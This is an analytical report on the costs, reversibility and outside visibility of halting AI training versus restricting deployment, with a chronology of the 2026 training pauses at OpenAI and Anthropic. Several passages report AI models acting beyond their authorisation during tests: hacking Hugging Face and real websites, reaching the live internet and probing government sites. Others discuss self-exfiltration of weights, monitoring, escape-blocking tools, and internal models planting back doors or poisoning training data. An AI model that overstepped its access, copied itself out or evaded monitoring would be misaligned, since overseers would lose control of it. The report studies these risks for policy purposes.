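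The leading company gives up more by halting when only it has sped up. Suppose it makes progress twice as fast as its rival. In six weeks of normal work, it would gain another six weeks of lead, measured at the rival's pace. If it halts for those six weeks, it loses six weeks of lead instead, which leaves it twelve weeks worse off than if it had kept going. If both companies have sped up equally, the leader loses six weeks of lead by halting, and each of those weeks represents more capability than before.

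Abu Baker argues that American companies are far enough ahead of China to slow down for about a month. That is reasonable for the United States as a whole, but a lead over China does not protect an individual company from its American rivals. The lead is also too short for a much longer halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably require an international agreement.

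### What makes the loss larger or smaller

A developer's losses from a halt probably rise sharply around the point where a rival takes the lead. As with a long restriction, some customers will leave for good, and the company will have less money for chips and research. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave too. Investors may move their money to the new leader, but they do not always punish a halt. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei disclosed the delay.

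A developer that halts training could also lose influence over how other companies behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic's safety practices spread to competitors, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. But Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the argument, also writes that many recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in such practices once candidates mentioned them. A halt could attract staff in the same way, though recruits who like cautious companies may still prefer one that is training new models.

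Halting only the largest runs leaves more research in place. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier runs, and possibly its small-scale capabilities research too, and moves people to alignment and product work. The company resumes training if its example doesn't persuade others to pause. If it keeps its small experiments going, it can test new methods throughout the halt. Stopping them makes the halt more thorough but gives up most of the progress that Cotra attributes to better methods. In both cases, the loss isn't open-ended because the company can start training again.

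A company that has fallen behind can copy some of what its rivals publish, which is usually quicker than discovering it independently. But the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so a developer that stops today can expect to learn less from others than it might have a few years ago. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of METR's best evidence because it might help competitors.

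Rivals can also slow down when the leader does. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of better American ones, a technique called distillation, and may steal algorithms or weights. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore predicts that a slowdown across American companies would slow China as well. If a six-week halt cut a follower's speed by a third, for instance, the lead would shrink by only four weeks. A company that halted alone would benefit less, because followers could keep copying other American developers.

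If all the leading companies halt together for the same period, their competitive ranking need not change. Each still pays for unused capacity and sells its next model later, but none loses customers to a rival that kept training. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing is attractive partly because companies could take more time for safety without giving up commercial advantage.

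### When a halt is the cheaper response

For the same model and length of time, a developer usually gives up less by restricting deployment than by halting training, because it loses similar sales either way but can continue its research under a restriction.

But the choice is often between a short halt and a long restriction, or between a halt and withdrawing a model that already earns a lot of money. To extend the illustrative figures to these cases, suppose an established model brings in $2 billion a month, half of which would move to the company's other models if it were withdrawn. If computing costs half of revenue and the freed chips are worth what they cost, withdrawing the model costs $500 million a month, before any refunds or broken contracts. The last two columns give the length of halt that would cost the same as each restriction.

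| Restriction | Cost | Equivalent halt if one later model is late | Equivalent halt if three later models are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model withheld for one month | $225 million | 24 days | 9 days |
| New model withheld for three months | $675 million | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Established model withdrawn for three months | $1.5 billion | 5 months | 9 weeks |

On these assumptions, a six-week halt costs less than withdrawing the established model for three months, even if the halt delays three later models. Whether it also costs less than withholding a new model for three months depends on how soon the company catches up. These figures leave out the cost of losing the lead, so the five-month equivalent is too long for a company only three months ahead.

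Timing also favours a halt when money is short. Withdrawing a product cuts revenue immediately, while a halt to pretraining may not affect sales until the next model would have come out. In the meantime, the company can raise money or cut other spending. Demand for its existing models may even grow enough to use the chips it had set aside for training.

The advantage disappears as the halt gets longer. The company first uses up its spare time before launch, then its best alternative uses for the chips, and eventually its lead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed of development as the risks change. This objection is strongest against a company that stops alone for longer than its lead. It is much weaker against delaying one training run by a few weeks, especially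 when research continues and the company would have needed the time for safety work anyway.

A restriction can also lose its main advantage if it keeps the company's own researchers from using a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did this in part, since it covered the company's foreign employees. If such an order lasted for months and applied to a model that staff relied on, the developer would lose both sales and research speed. Delaying the next pretraining run for the same period would leave the current model available to customers and researchers, and could easily harm the developer less.

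## Which decision can be undone, and at what price

A developer can reverse a decision without undoing its effects. It can reopen access to a withheld model within days, but customers who have moved to a rival may not come back. Withdrawing a dangerous model does not repair a power grid that someone has already attacked with the model's help.

### Reopening access and restarting training

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. When Anthropic restored access, it could not do so everywhere at once, and promised to bring the model back to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

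Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, cannot be undone, because the developer does not control the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this kind of release "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model later but not the reverse. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats such releases as irreversible.

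If a model turns out to be dangerous after its weights are published, the developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Attackers can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and one skilled group can pass the altered copy to people who could not have made it. The developer then has to rely on defences elsewhere, such as companies fixing the software that the model could attack. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat a lower level of ability as dangerous when they plan to publish weights. They also favour releasing in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Z.AI could have reversed the release at any point before publishing them.

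Training is also easy to restart in principle, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can load the last one after a halt. OpenAI took much longer after the Hugging Face break-in than a company that cared only about speed would need, because it wanted safer conditions first. It quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. In mid-August, OpenAI still had many Astra workloads waiting to move to more secure systems, and it wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

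A lost lead is harder to get back, although growing computing capacity helps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose capacity doubles every six months. After a year's delay, it has four times as many chips, so it could follow its original research path using an eighth of them instead of half. If it kept using half, it would move faster than originally planned. In Gan's scenario, quadrupling the chips doubles the speed of research. By that rule, a company that stopped all capability research for a year at the start of an 18-month path would finish about five months late instead of twelve. A rival following the same path six months behind would overtake it during the halt but lose the lead again around month 21.

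This recovery depends on the chips still arriving on schedule, and a company that has fallen behind may be unable to pay for them.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied choices of this kind since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). In the paper's basic problem, an owner must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the owner will soon learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because the owner can use that information to decide. Economists call this benefit option value.

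Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The first term is the average result when the owner learns the true values before picking the better choice, and the second is the average result when the owner must choose beforehand using averages. Choosing with more information can't give a worse average result, so option value is never negative.

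Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher shows that the two are formally equivalent. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now yields $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386. The owner should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable, and the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

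Waiting isn't always best. If the factory cost less than $642, or the chance of a price rise were above 88%, the owner should build immediately because a year's lost sales would outweigh the value of the information. Bernanke's general rule is to make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Sometimes there is no chance to wait because a rival is about to take the whole market. Delay also gains nothing when there is nothing to learn, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out.

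### Withholding a release

The same method applies to a release. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and three months of testing would show whether it is. The delay costs $675 million, as in the earlier example of a three-month restriction. Releasing a safe model is worth $5 billion. Releasing a dangerous one causes a net loss of $15 billion if the developer publishes the weights, counting harm to both the public and the company. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can cut off access when the harm begins, which limits the loss to $2 billion.

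| Choice | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 | $3.0 billion |
| Test, then publish the weights if safe | 0.9 × (5 − 0.675) | $3.9 billion |
| Sell access now | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 | $4.3 billion |
| Test, then sell access if safe | 0.9 × (5 − 0.675) | $3.9 billion |

For the same model and the same odds, testing first gains about $890 million if the developer plans to publish the weights, but loses about $410 million if it plans to sell access. Testing first is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 4% for published weights, or about 25% for hosted access.

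This assumes the tests are perfect. If they catch half of dangerous models, testing before publishing the weights gains only about $110 million.

### Delaying a training run

Delaying a training run is harder to assess because some of the information may come only from the run itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by scaling up a technology. Testers can learn a great deal about a finished model while the company withholds it. If the company delays the training run instead, the new model doesn't exist yet, so testers have to learn from older or smaller ones.

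Suppose a planned run has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned model that causes a net loss of $200 billion, and otherwise produces a model worth $10 billion. A six-week delay costs about $400 million, based on the earlier example of a halt that delays one later model. If the run has a problem, researchers have a 50% chance of finding and fixing it during the delay. The expected benefit of the delay is 0.01 × 0.5 × $210 billion, or $1.05 billion. However, the delay may also permanently end the company's lead, which would cost it another $5 billion.

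| What researchers learn during the delay | Chance of losing the lead for good | Net gain or loss from delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to fix half of such problems | None | $650 million gain |
| Enough to fix half of such problems | 10% | $150 million gain |
| Enough to fix half of such problems | 20% | $350 million loss |
| Nothing useful | None | $400 million loss |
| Nothing useful | 10% | $900 million loss |

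Nobody knows how much safety researchers could achieve in six weeks. In Gan's scenario, a developer that devotes all its chips to safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, which would reduce it by about 28% in six weeks. With that figure in the example, even a 4% chance of losing the lead would cancel the gain from delaying. But Gan fitted the rate to forecasters' judgements because there are no measurements. The example also leaves out a benefit included in Gan's model, that safety knowledge continues to protect every later generation of AI models.

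Developers can learn some of what they need to know by scaling up in small steps. In August, OpenAI used its smaller RL runs to study its models' behaviour and test its safeguards before its largest run. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a similar policy of limiting how fast a technology may grow and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. If the small runs go badly, the company can still cancel the large one. But neither waiting nor small runs will reveal a dangerous behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

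### Four mistakes

A developer can be too cautious or not cautious enough with either response.

| Mistake | Can the developer reverse it? | Can it recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a safe model | Yes, usually within days | Mostly, though some customers may have left |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Yes if hosted, no if it published the weights | No, but withdrawing a hosted model prevents further harm |
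| Halting training needlessly | Yes, from a saved copy | Partly, if it can regain its lead |
| Continuing to train a misaligned model | Yes, while it still controls the model | Possibly not |

The withdrawal of Fable 5 probably restricted a safe model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after it changed them. Reversing such a mistake doesn't always undo all the harm to customers. If a company was relying on the model to find flaws in its software, an attacker may have found them first while the model was unavailable.

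A needless halt is harder to recognise. If a company stops training, investigates and finds nothing, it can only learn whether the run would have gone wrong by continuing it. Managers who see what the halt cost but no clear benefit may be slower to halt the next time, even if the first halt was sensible.

Continuing to train a misaligned model can do permanent harm even if the developer never releases it. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services during an internal test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributed this to the model continuing to believe it was in a simulation despite evidence that it had reached the live internet (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

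The companies kept control of their models in these incidents. If a more capable model copied its own weights to computers elsewhere, the effect would be much like its developer having published them. Restoring an earlier saved copy would not remove the copies outside. Gan assumes, for modeling purposes, that a loss of human control is irreversible, and separates the danger of training a stronger model from that of running an existing one. While it lasts, a pause removes only the danger from training. A company that halts training because its current model is misaligned therefore also has to restrict or stop internal deployment.

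A misaligned model could also damage the company's defences. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it later found that one was misaligned, it would have to check all the code and settings that model had touched, and might not be able to trust its other models to help.

A developer can limit this danger by stopping suspicious activity quickly. Under OpenAI's August rules, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Stopping one task for an hour does almost no harm if the alarm is false, so the company can do this often. But a model that is good at hacking could do a lot of damage in the hour before staff pause it. According to Nolan, Anthropic has a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts automatically,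 without waiting for a human decision.

### Why an easy way back weakens a promise

A halt is less risky for a developer if it can restart training whenever it likes, but this also makes its promise to halt less reliable. Customers find out the same day when a company lifts a restriction, whereas it can restart a training run without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed their summer pauses only after training had resumed, so outsiders could not have objected if either company had resumed too soon.

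A company could give outsiders more reason to believe in its halt by making it harder to reverse, for example by leasing its training chips to someone else for six months. But if its researchers solved the problem after six weeks, the company could not use what they had learned to resume training early.

The same reasoning can lead a developer to delay a halt. If it thinks it could lose its lead permanently, halting is also partly irreversible, and it may want more evidence first. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. Governments may want to wait for better science before they spend money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent. In such cases the decision depends on which loss is larger and more likely, and on what people will learn before they have to act, so option value doesn't automatically favour caution.

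A developer will tend to answer those questions in favour of continuing, because it would bear the whole cost of losing its lead but only part of the harm from a misaligned model. In the training example, the six-week delay was worth $1.05 billion when the company counted the full $200 billion loss. If it counts only $20 billion, the benefit falls to $150 million, less than the $400 million cost of the delay. The company would then continue training even if it and the public agreed about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this conflict of interest, since a firm in it may ignore some of the harm it causes or keep an unusually large share of the gains.

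Early evidence of misalignment is also often ambiguous, which gives a company that wants to continue a respectable reason to ask for another week of tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. A company that sets the conditions for a halt in advance has less room to keep asking for more evidence once a valuable training run is under way.

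## What outsiders can see of each response

A customer, journalist, rival or regulator without special access can check many claims about a restriction directly, but can only infer a halt from its side effects.

### Checking a restriction

The simplest way to check whether a developer has restricted a model is to try to use it. A customer who requests the model through the developer's API gets either an answer or an error message, and thousands of customers make such requests every day for their own purposes. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, anyone with an account could confirm it within minutes. Outsiders can also check the developer's product and price lists, since a developer that wants the public to buy a model has little reason to leave it off.

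Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before a release. In the card for its June models, Anthropic stated who would get Fable 5 and who would get Mythos 5. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. If a large developer makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That sum is trivial for these companies, but a customer could also expose a false claim about public access by logging in.

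Partners can confirm that they have a restricted model and describe what they do with it, but they cannot confirm who else has it. One unapproved user with a working account would disprove a claim that only approved partners have access. Error messages shown to people without access cannot prove the claim, because they would see the same messages if the developer secretly gave the model to a government or a favoured customer. The developer could also sell the model under a different name. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the general public cannot openly buy a model, but much less confident that nobody outside the company is using it.

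### Looking for signs of a halt

Release dates are the most obvious sign of whether a company is still training models, but they come late because a developer has usually finished training a model weeks or months before it goes on sale. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), dated 28 May, that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. It released Fable 5 twelve days later. If Anthropic had stopped all training in the middle of May, it might still have released both models on those dates.

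Hiring is slow to respond too, because companies plan it months in advance. A halt may not change staff numbers at all, since the company can reassign people, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run. If a company did stop recruiting, the reason might be that it was short of money, or that its models were doing work it would once have hired people to do.

A data centre's electricity use may not show whether a developer has halted training. It would fall if the training chips stood idle, but the developer will probably put them to other work. Even someone who could read the meter would struggle to tell serving customers or running small experiments from a large training run. If several companies rent space in the building, it is even harder to infer from the total what any one of them is doing.

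Outsiders can learn even less about a short halt from a developer's purchases of computing capacity. If one training run started six weeks late, Anthropic would have no reason to cancel its long-term leases. A new lease would not rule out a halt either, since the company may want the chips for customers.

Leaks can provide more direct evidence. In March 2026 a data leak revealed Claude Mythos before Anthropic had announced it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was already testing the model. In a leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. The leak did not show whether Anthropic was training another model. A single document can reveal a training run, but to establish that a company has no runs at all, a source would have to know everything its chips were doing.

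### What three months without a release tells an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a gap in releases should change an observer's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the gap if training has stopped ÷ chance of the gap if training continues)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has stopped all training. Suppose also that a developer that is still training releases models at random times, once every four months on average. The chance that such a developer releases nothing in t months is e^(−t/4), which is 47% for three months.

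A developer that has stopped training may still have finished models to release. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it releases one in the first three months, and that it has none left after that. The chance of three months without a release is then 70%, about 1.5 times as high as if training had continued. Such a gap therefore raises the observer's estimate of the chance that training has stopped from 5% to only 7%.

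The table keeps the same starting belief and the same 70% chance of a gap after a halt:

| Average time between releases | Time without a release | Chance of this if training continues | Belief that training has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 47% | 7% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 22% | 14% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 5% | 43% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 5% | 43% |

A three-month gap between releases would be unusual for a company that normally releases a model every month, but not for one that releases one every four months. Even if a halt made any release impossible, the observer's belief would rise only to 10% in the first case.

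Real release schedules are probably more regular than this. If a developer always waits four or five months between models, an observer learns nothing from three months without a release, because that gap would occur whether or not the developer had stopped training. A short halt is even harder to detect, because it might delay the next model by two weeks, which is well within the normal variation. Outsiders know about OpenAI's two-week pause in RL because OpenAI announced it.

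The example also leaves out a third possibility, that the developer has trained a new model and is keeping it for itself. Suppose the observer initially gives this a 10% probability and business as usual 85%, and that a company withholding a model has a 90% chance of releasing nothing else in three months. A three-month gap then raises the probability of a withheld model from 10% to 17%, and that of a halt from 5% to just under 7%, so the observer should become more suspicious of hidden progress than of a hidden halt.

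Several weak signs together are stronger evidence than one. If hiring and electricity use also fell during the three-month gap, and each fall was 1.5 times as likely during a halt as otherwise, the three signs together would raise the observer's belief in a halt from 5% to about 15%. But this figure is right only if the signs are independent. A company running out of money might delay its next model, stop hiring and switch off chips at the same time, so the true figure should be lower.

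### What a restriction leaves hidden

Internal deployment is the largest activity that a developer can hide from outsiders under a deployment restriction. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of a developer's internal models. This use requires no outside customers.

In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the general public while its own staff used the model heavily, as it acknowledged in a risk report. The company examined several ways such a model could do damage from inside, including putting back doors in code to help future misaligned models and poisoning those models' training data, two kinds of damage that the public restriction did nothing to prevent.

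Outsiders knew that Mythos Preview existed, but they did not learn of "Model 2" until 14 August, when Anthropic described it in its next risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using the model heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to sell.

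Anyone judging Anthropic by its products that summer would have underestimated its best model, though it is unclear by how much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had not released it. Model 2 might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous, or the company might fear that releasing it would speed up rivals.

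If Anthropic had held Model 2 back because it was dangerous, customers would have seen no difference. A developer can withhold a model without announcing a restriction, and outsiders then have nothing to check because they do not know the model's name.

The terms given to partners are also mostly private. Anthropic published the prices for Mythos Preview and named its main launch partners, but a customer cannot inspect the individual contracts. The transparency report required by SB 53 has to cover only restrictions that apply generally, so developers do not have to include terms specific to one partner. Two partners could have the same model with different safeguards and permitted uses, and the public might never find out.

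The quality of safeguards is hard to judge even when a developer has announced them. Researchers can test the filters on a public product, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but not whether the company applies those filters everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, about fifteen months after the gap began.

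A developer can miss what its own models are doing. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. An honest developer could therefore mistakenly tell the public that an internal model was well contained.

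### What developers must disclose about internal use

SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that the framework must also cover models that only employees use. It must describe how the developer assesses and reduces risks before using a model extensively inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around internal oversight.

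The public can read this general policy, but usually can't see what the company finds when applying it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a transparency report. A model shared with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't need one either.

Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They use a confidential portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. Cal OES may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

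California's legislators had considered making more of this public. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without the audits, even the officials who receive a summary have to rely largely on the developer's account.

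The law requires developers to report certain incidents to the state sooner, within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the report form has a question about whether the incident involved internal use. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests either. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information on incidents. The law does not require a similar report on the quarterly summaries, and it does not require developers to say when they start or stop a training run.

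SB 53 gives outsiders one indirect source of information by protecting some employees who report problems. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. An employee who knew that a company had secretly resumed training would be protected only if they also had reasonable cause to believe that this was dangerous or illegal.

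Under the EU's AI Act, developers make disclosures directly to regulators that are similar to those in California's public transparency reports, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety chapter, which appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk".

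Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework. Kennedys, another law firm, says the framework should cover models in development and in use as well as those on the market, but that a full risk assessment must be completed before a model goes on the market. A company that never sells a model in Europe therefore doesn't reach that deadline.

It is also unclear how far the AI Act itself applies to internal models. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, says the rules do not cover purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. On a broader reading, the Act covers a model deployed internally unless the company built and uses it solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that a model reserved for AI research fits this exception, although AI research is the kind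 of internal use that worries Apollo Research most.

The timetable also leaves a gap. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

Anthropic discloses more about its internal models in its risk reports than either law requires. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published.

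These reports cover every publicly deployed model but only some internal ones. Anthropic must include an internal model if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. If an internal model's risks significantly exceed anything Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that they do. That decision may come some time after staff begin using the model. An internal model only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor may never have to be included, however much staff use it.

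The condition was broader in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. An internal model could then qualify because of any of the main risks in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons, but by July only misalignment and automated research counted. Anthropic did tighten another rule, promising to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. But Anthropic's list of versions (2026) runs from 3.0 in February to 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic can therefore narrow what outsiders will learn by revising the policy again.

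Outside review helps to some extent. After examining part of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic's judgement about its models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The public version had five redacted passages. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

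### Outside access and inside activity

Outsiders can see restrictions more easily than halts because restrictions usually limit access from outside the company, while halts affect work inside it. Restrictions on the company's own staff are not easier to see in this way.

The US government's June order against Anthropic covered access by both customers and employees. Customers could see at once that they had lost Fable 5, but not whether Anthropic had also cut off its foreign employees, as the order required. Outsiders also can't see whether Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait it has adopted before its researchers use a new frontier model. If a team started on the third day, prices and customers' accounts would stay the same.

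A halt can also become partly visible if it involves an outside party. If a developer leased its training chips to another company, that company would know it controlled those chips, but it could not tell whether the developer was training a model on others.

How much a visible restriction reassures the public depends on whether the danger is misuse or misalignment. Customers can check much of what matters for misuse, but when a misaligned model is kept off the market, they can't see what it does during training or when employees use it. A developer that promises to keep a misaligned model away from its own staff needs as much trust as one that promises to stop training it, unless it admits embedded evaluators or lets someone monitor its computing capacity.

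## The training halts of 2026: scope, length and disclosure

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two development halts. All four stopped only part of the company's training and left its released models on sale. Three followed incidents in which models did things their developers had not authorised, and the fourth was a precaution.

### OpenAI's two-week pause in RL

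The first halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This limited research use of existing models. OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned RL run and many of its Astra and cybersecurity workloads.

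Fortune reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the halt, which it called the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI did not mention stopping any pretraining. It moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, so work meant to make models more capable probably waited longest.

OpenAI described the two-week pause on 18 August without saying when it had begun or ended. Since the pause was already over, it must have begun by 4 August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, but this may refer to the immediate limits on research use. Axios had already reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra. A White House official said the company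 had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model's release.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it ever began the largest RL run, so the longest part of its summer halt has no public end date. If the run had started by late September, the next halt would probably have stopped it again. OpenAI may then have restarted the run when it resumed frontier RL on 1 October, but a general statement that RL has resumed doesn't establish that.

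### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic halted some training after it found that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed this in a blog post on 31 August, summarised in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The company had stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, in-house tests of them. For several weeks it had also stopped training those models in its higher-risk RL environments, the software settings in which a model practises tasks.

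Most RL had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments were still closed until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring tools. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the same events more broadly, as a pause in the training of unreleased models. Mills and Sabin's more specific account implies that Anthropic could continue RL in environments it considered less risky.

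On 19 August, less than two weeks before this announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause had almost certainly begun by then, because it was a stop of several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August.

Anthropic could reply that its earlier argument was about a different question. According to Mills and Sabin, the company had argued that advancing capabilities gave no immediate reason to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, which is compatible with closing certain environments after specific incidents. But a reader of the August article would have concluded, probably wrongly, that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

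### OpenAI's September halt

OpenAI halted training again after one of its research models gained limited internet access without authorisation. The company stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to an early Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October.

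OpenAI's September halt was unusual because it restricted internal deployment as well as training. Describing it as "paused training" therefore understates how much research OpenAI gave up, though the halt lasted less than two weeks.

OpenAI kept using some of its models for security work. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers around its research systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), these agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

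Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts eleven days of suspension before the restart on 1 October, which puts the start of the halt on 20 September. The public learned of the halt on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents involving its agents and federal government websites. Condon wrote as if OpenAI had decided on the halt in those hours.

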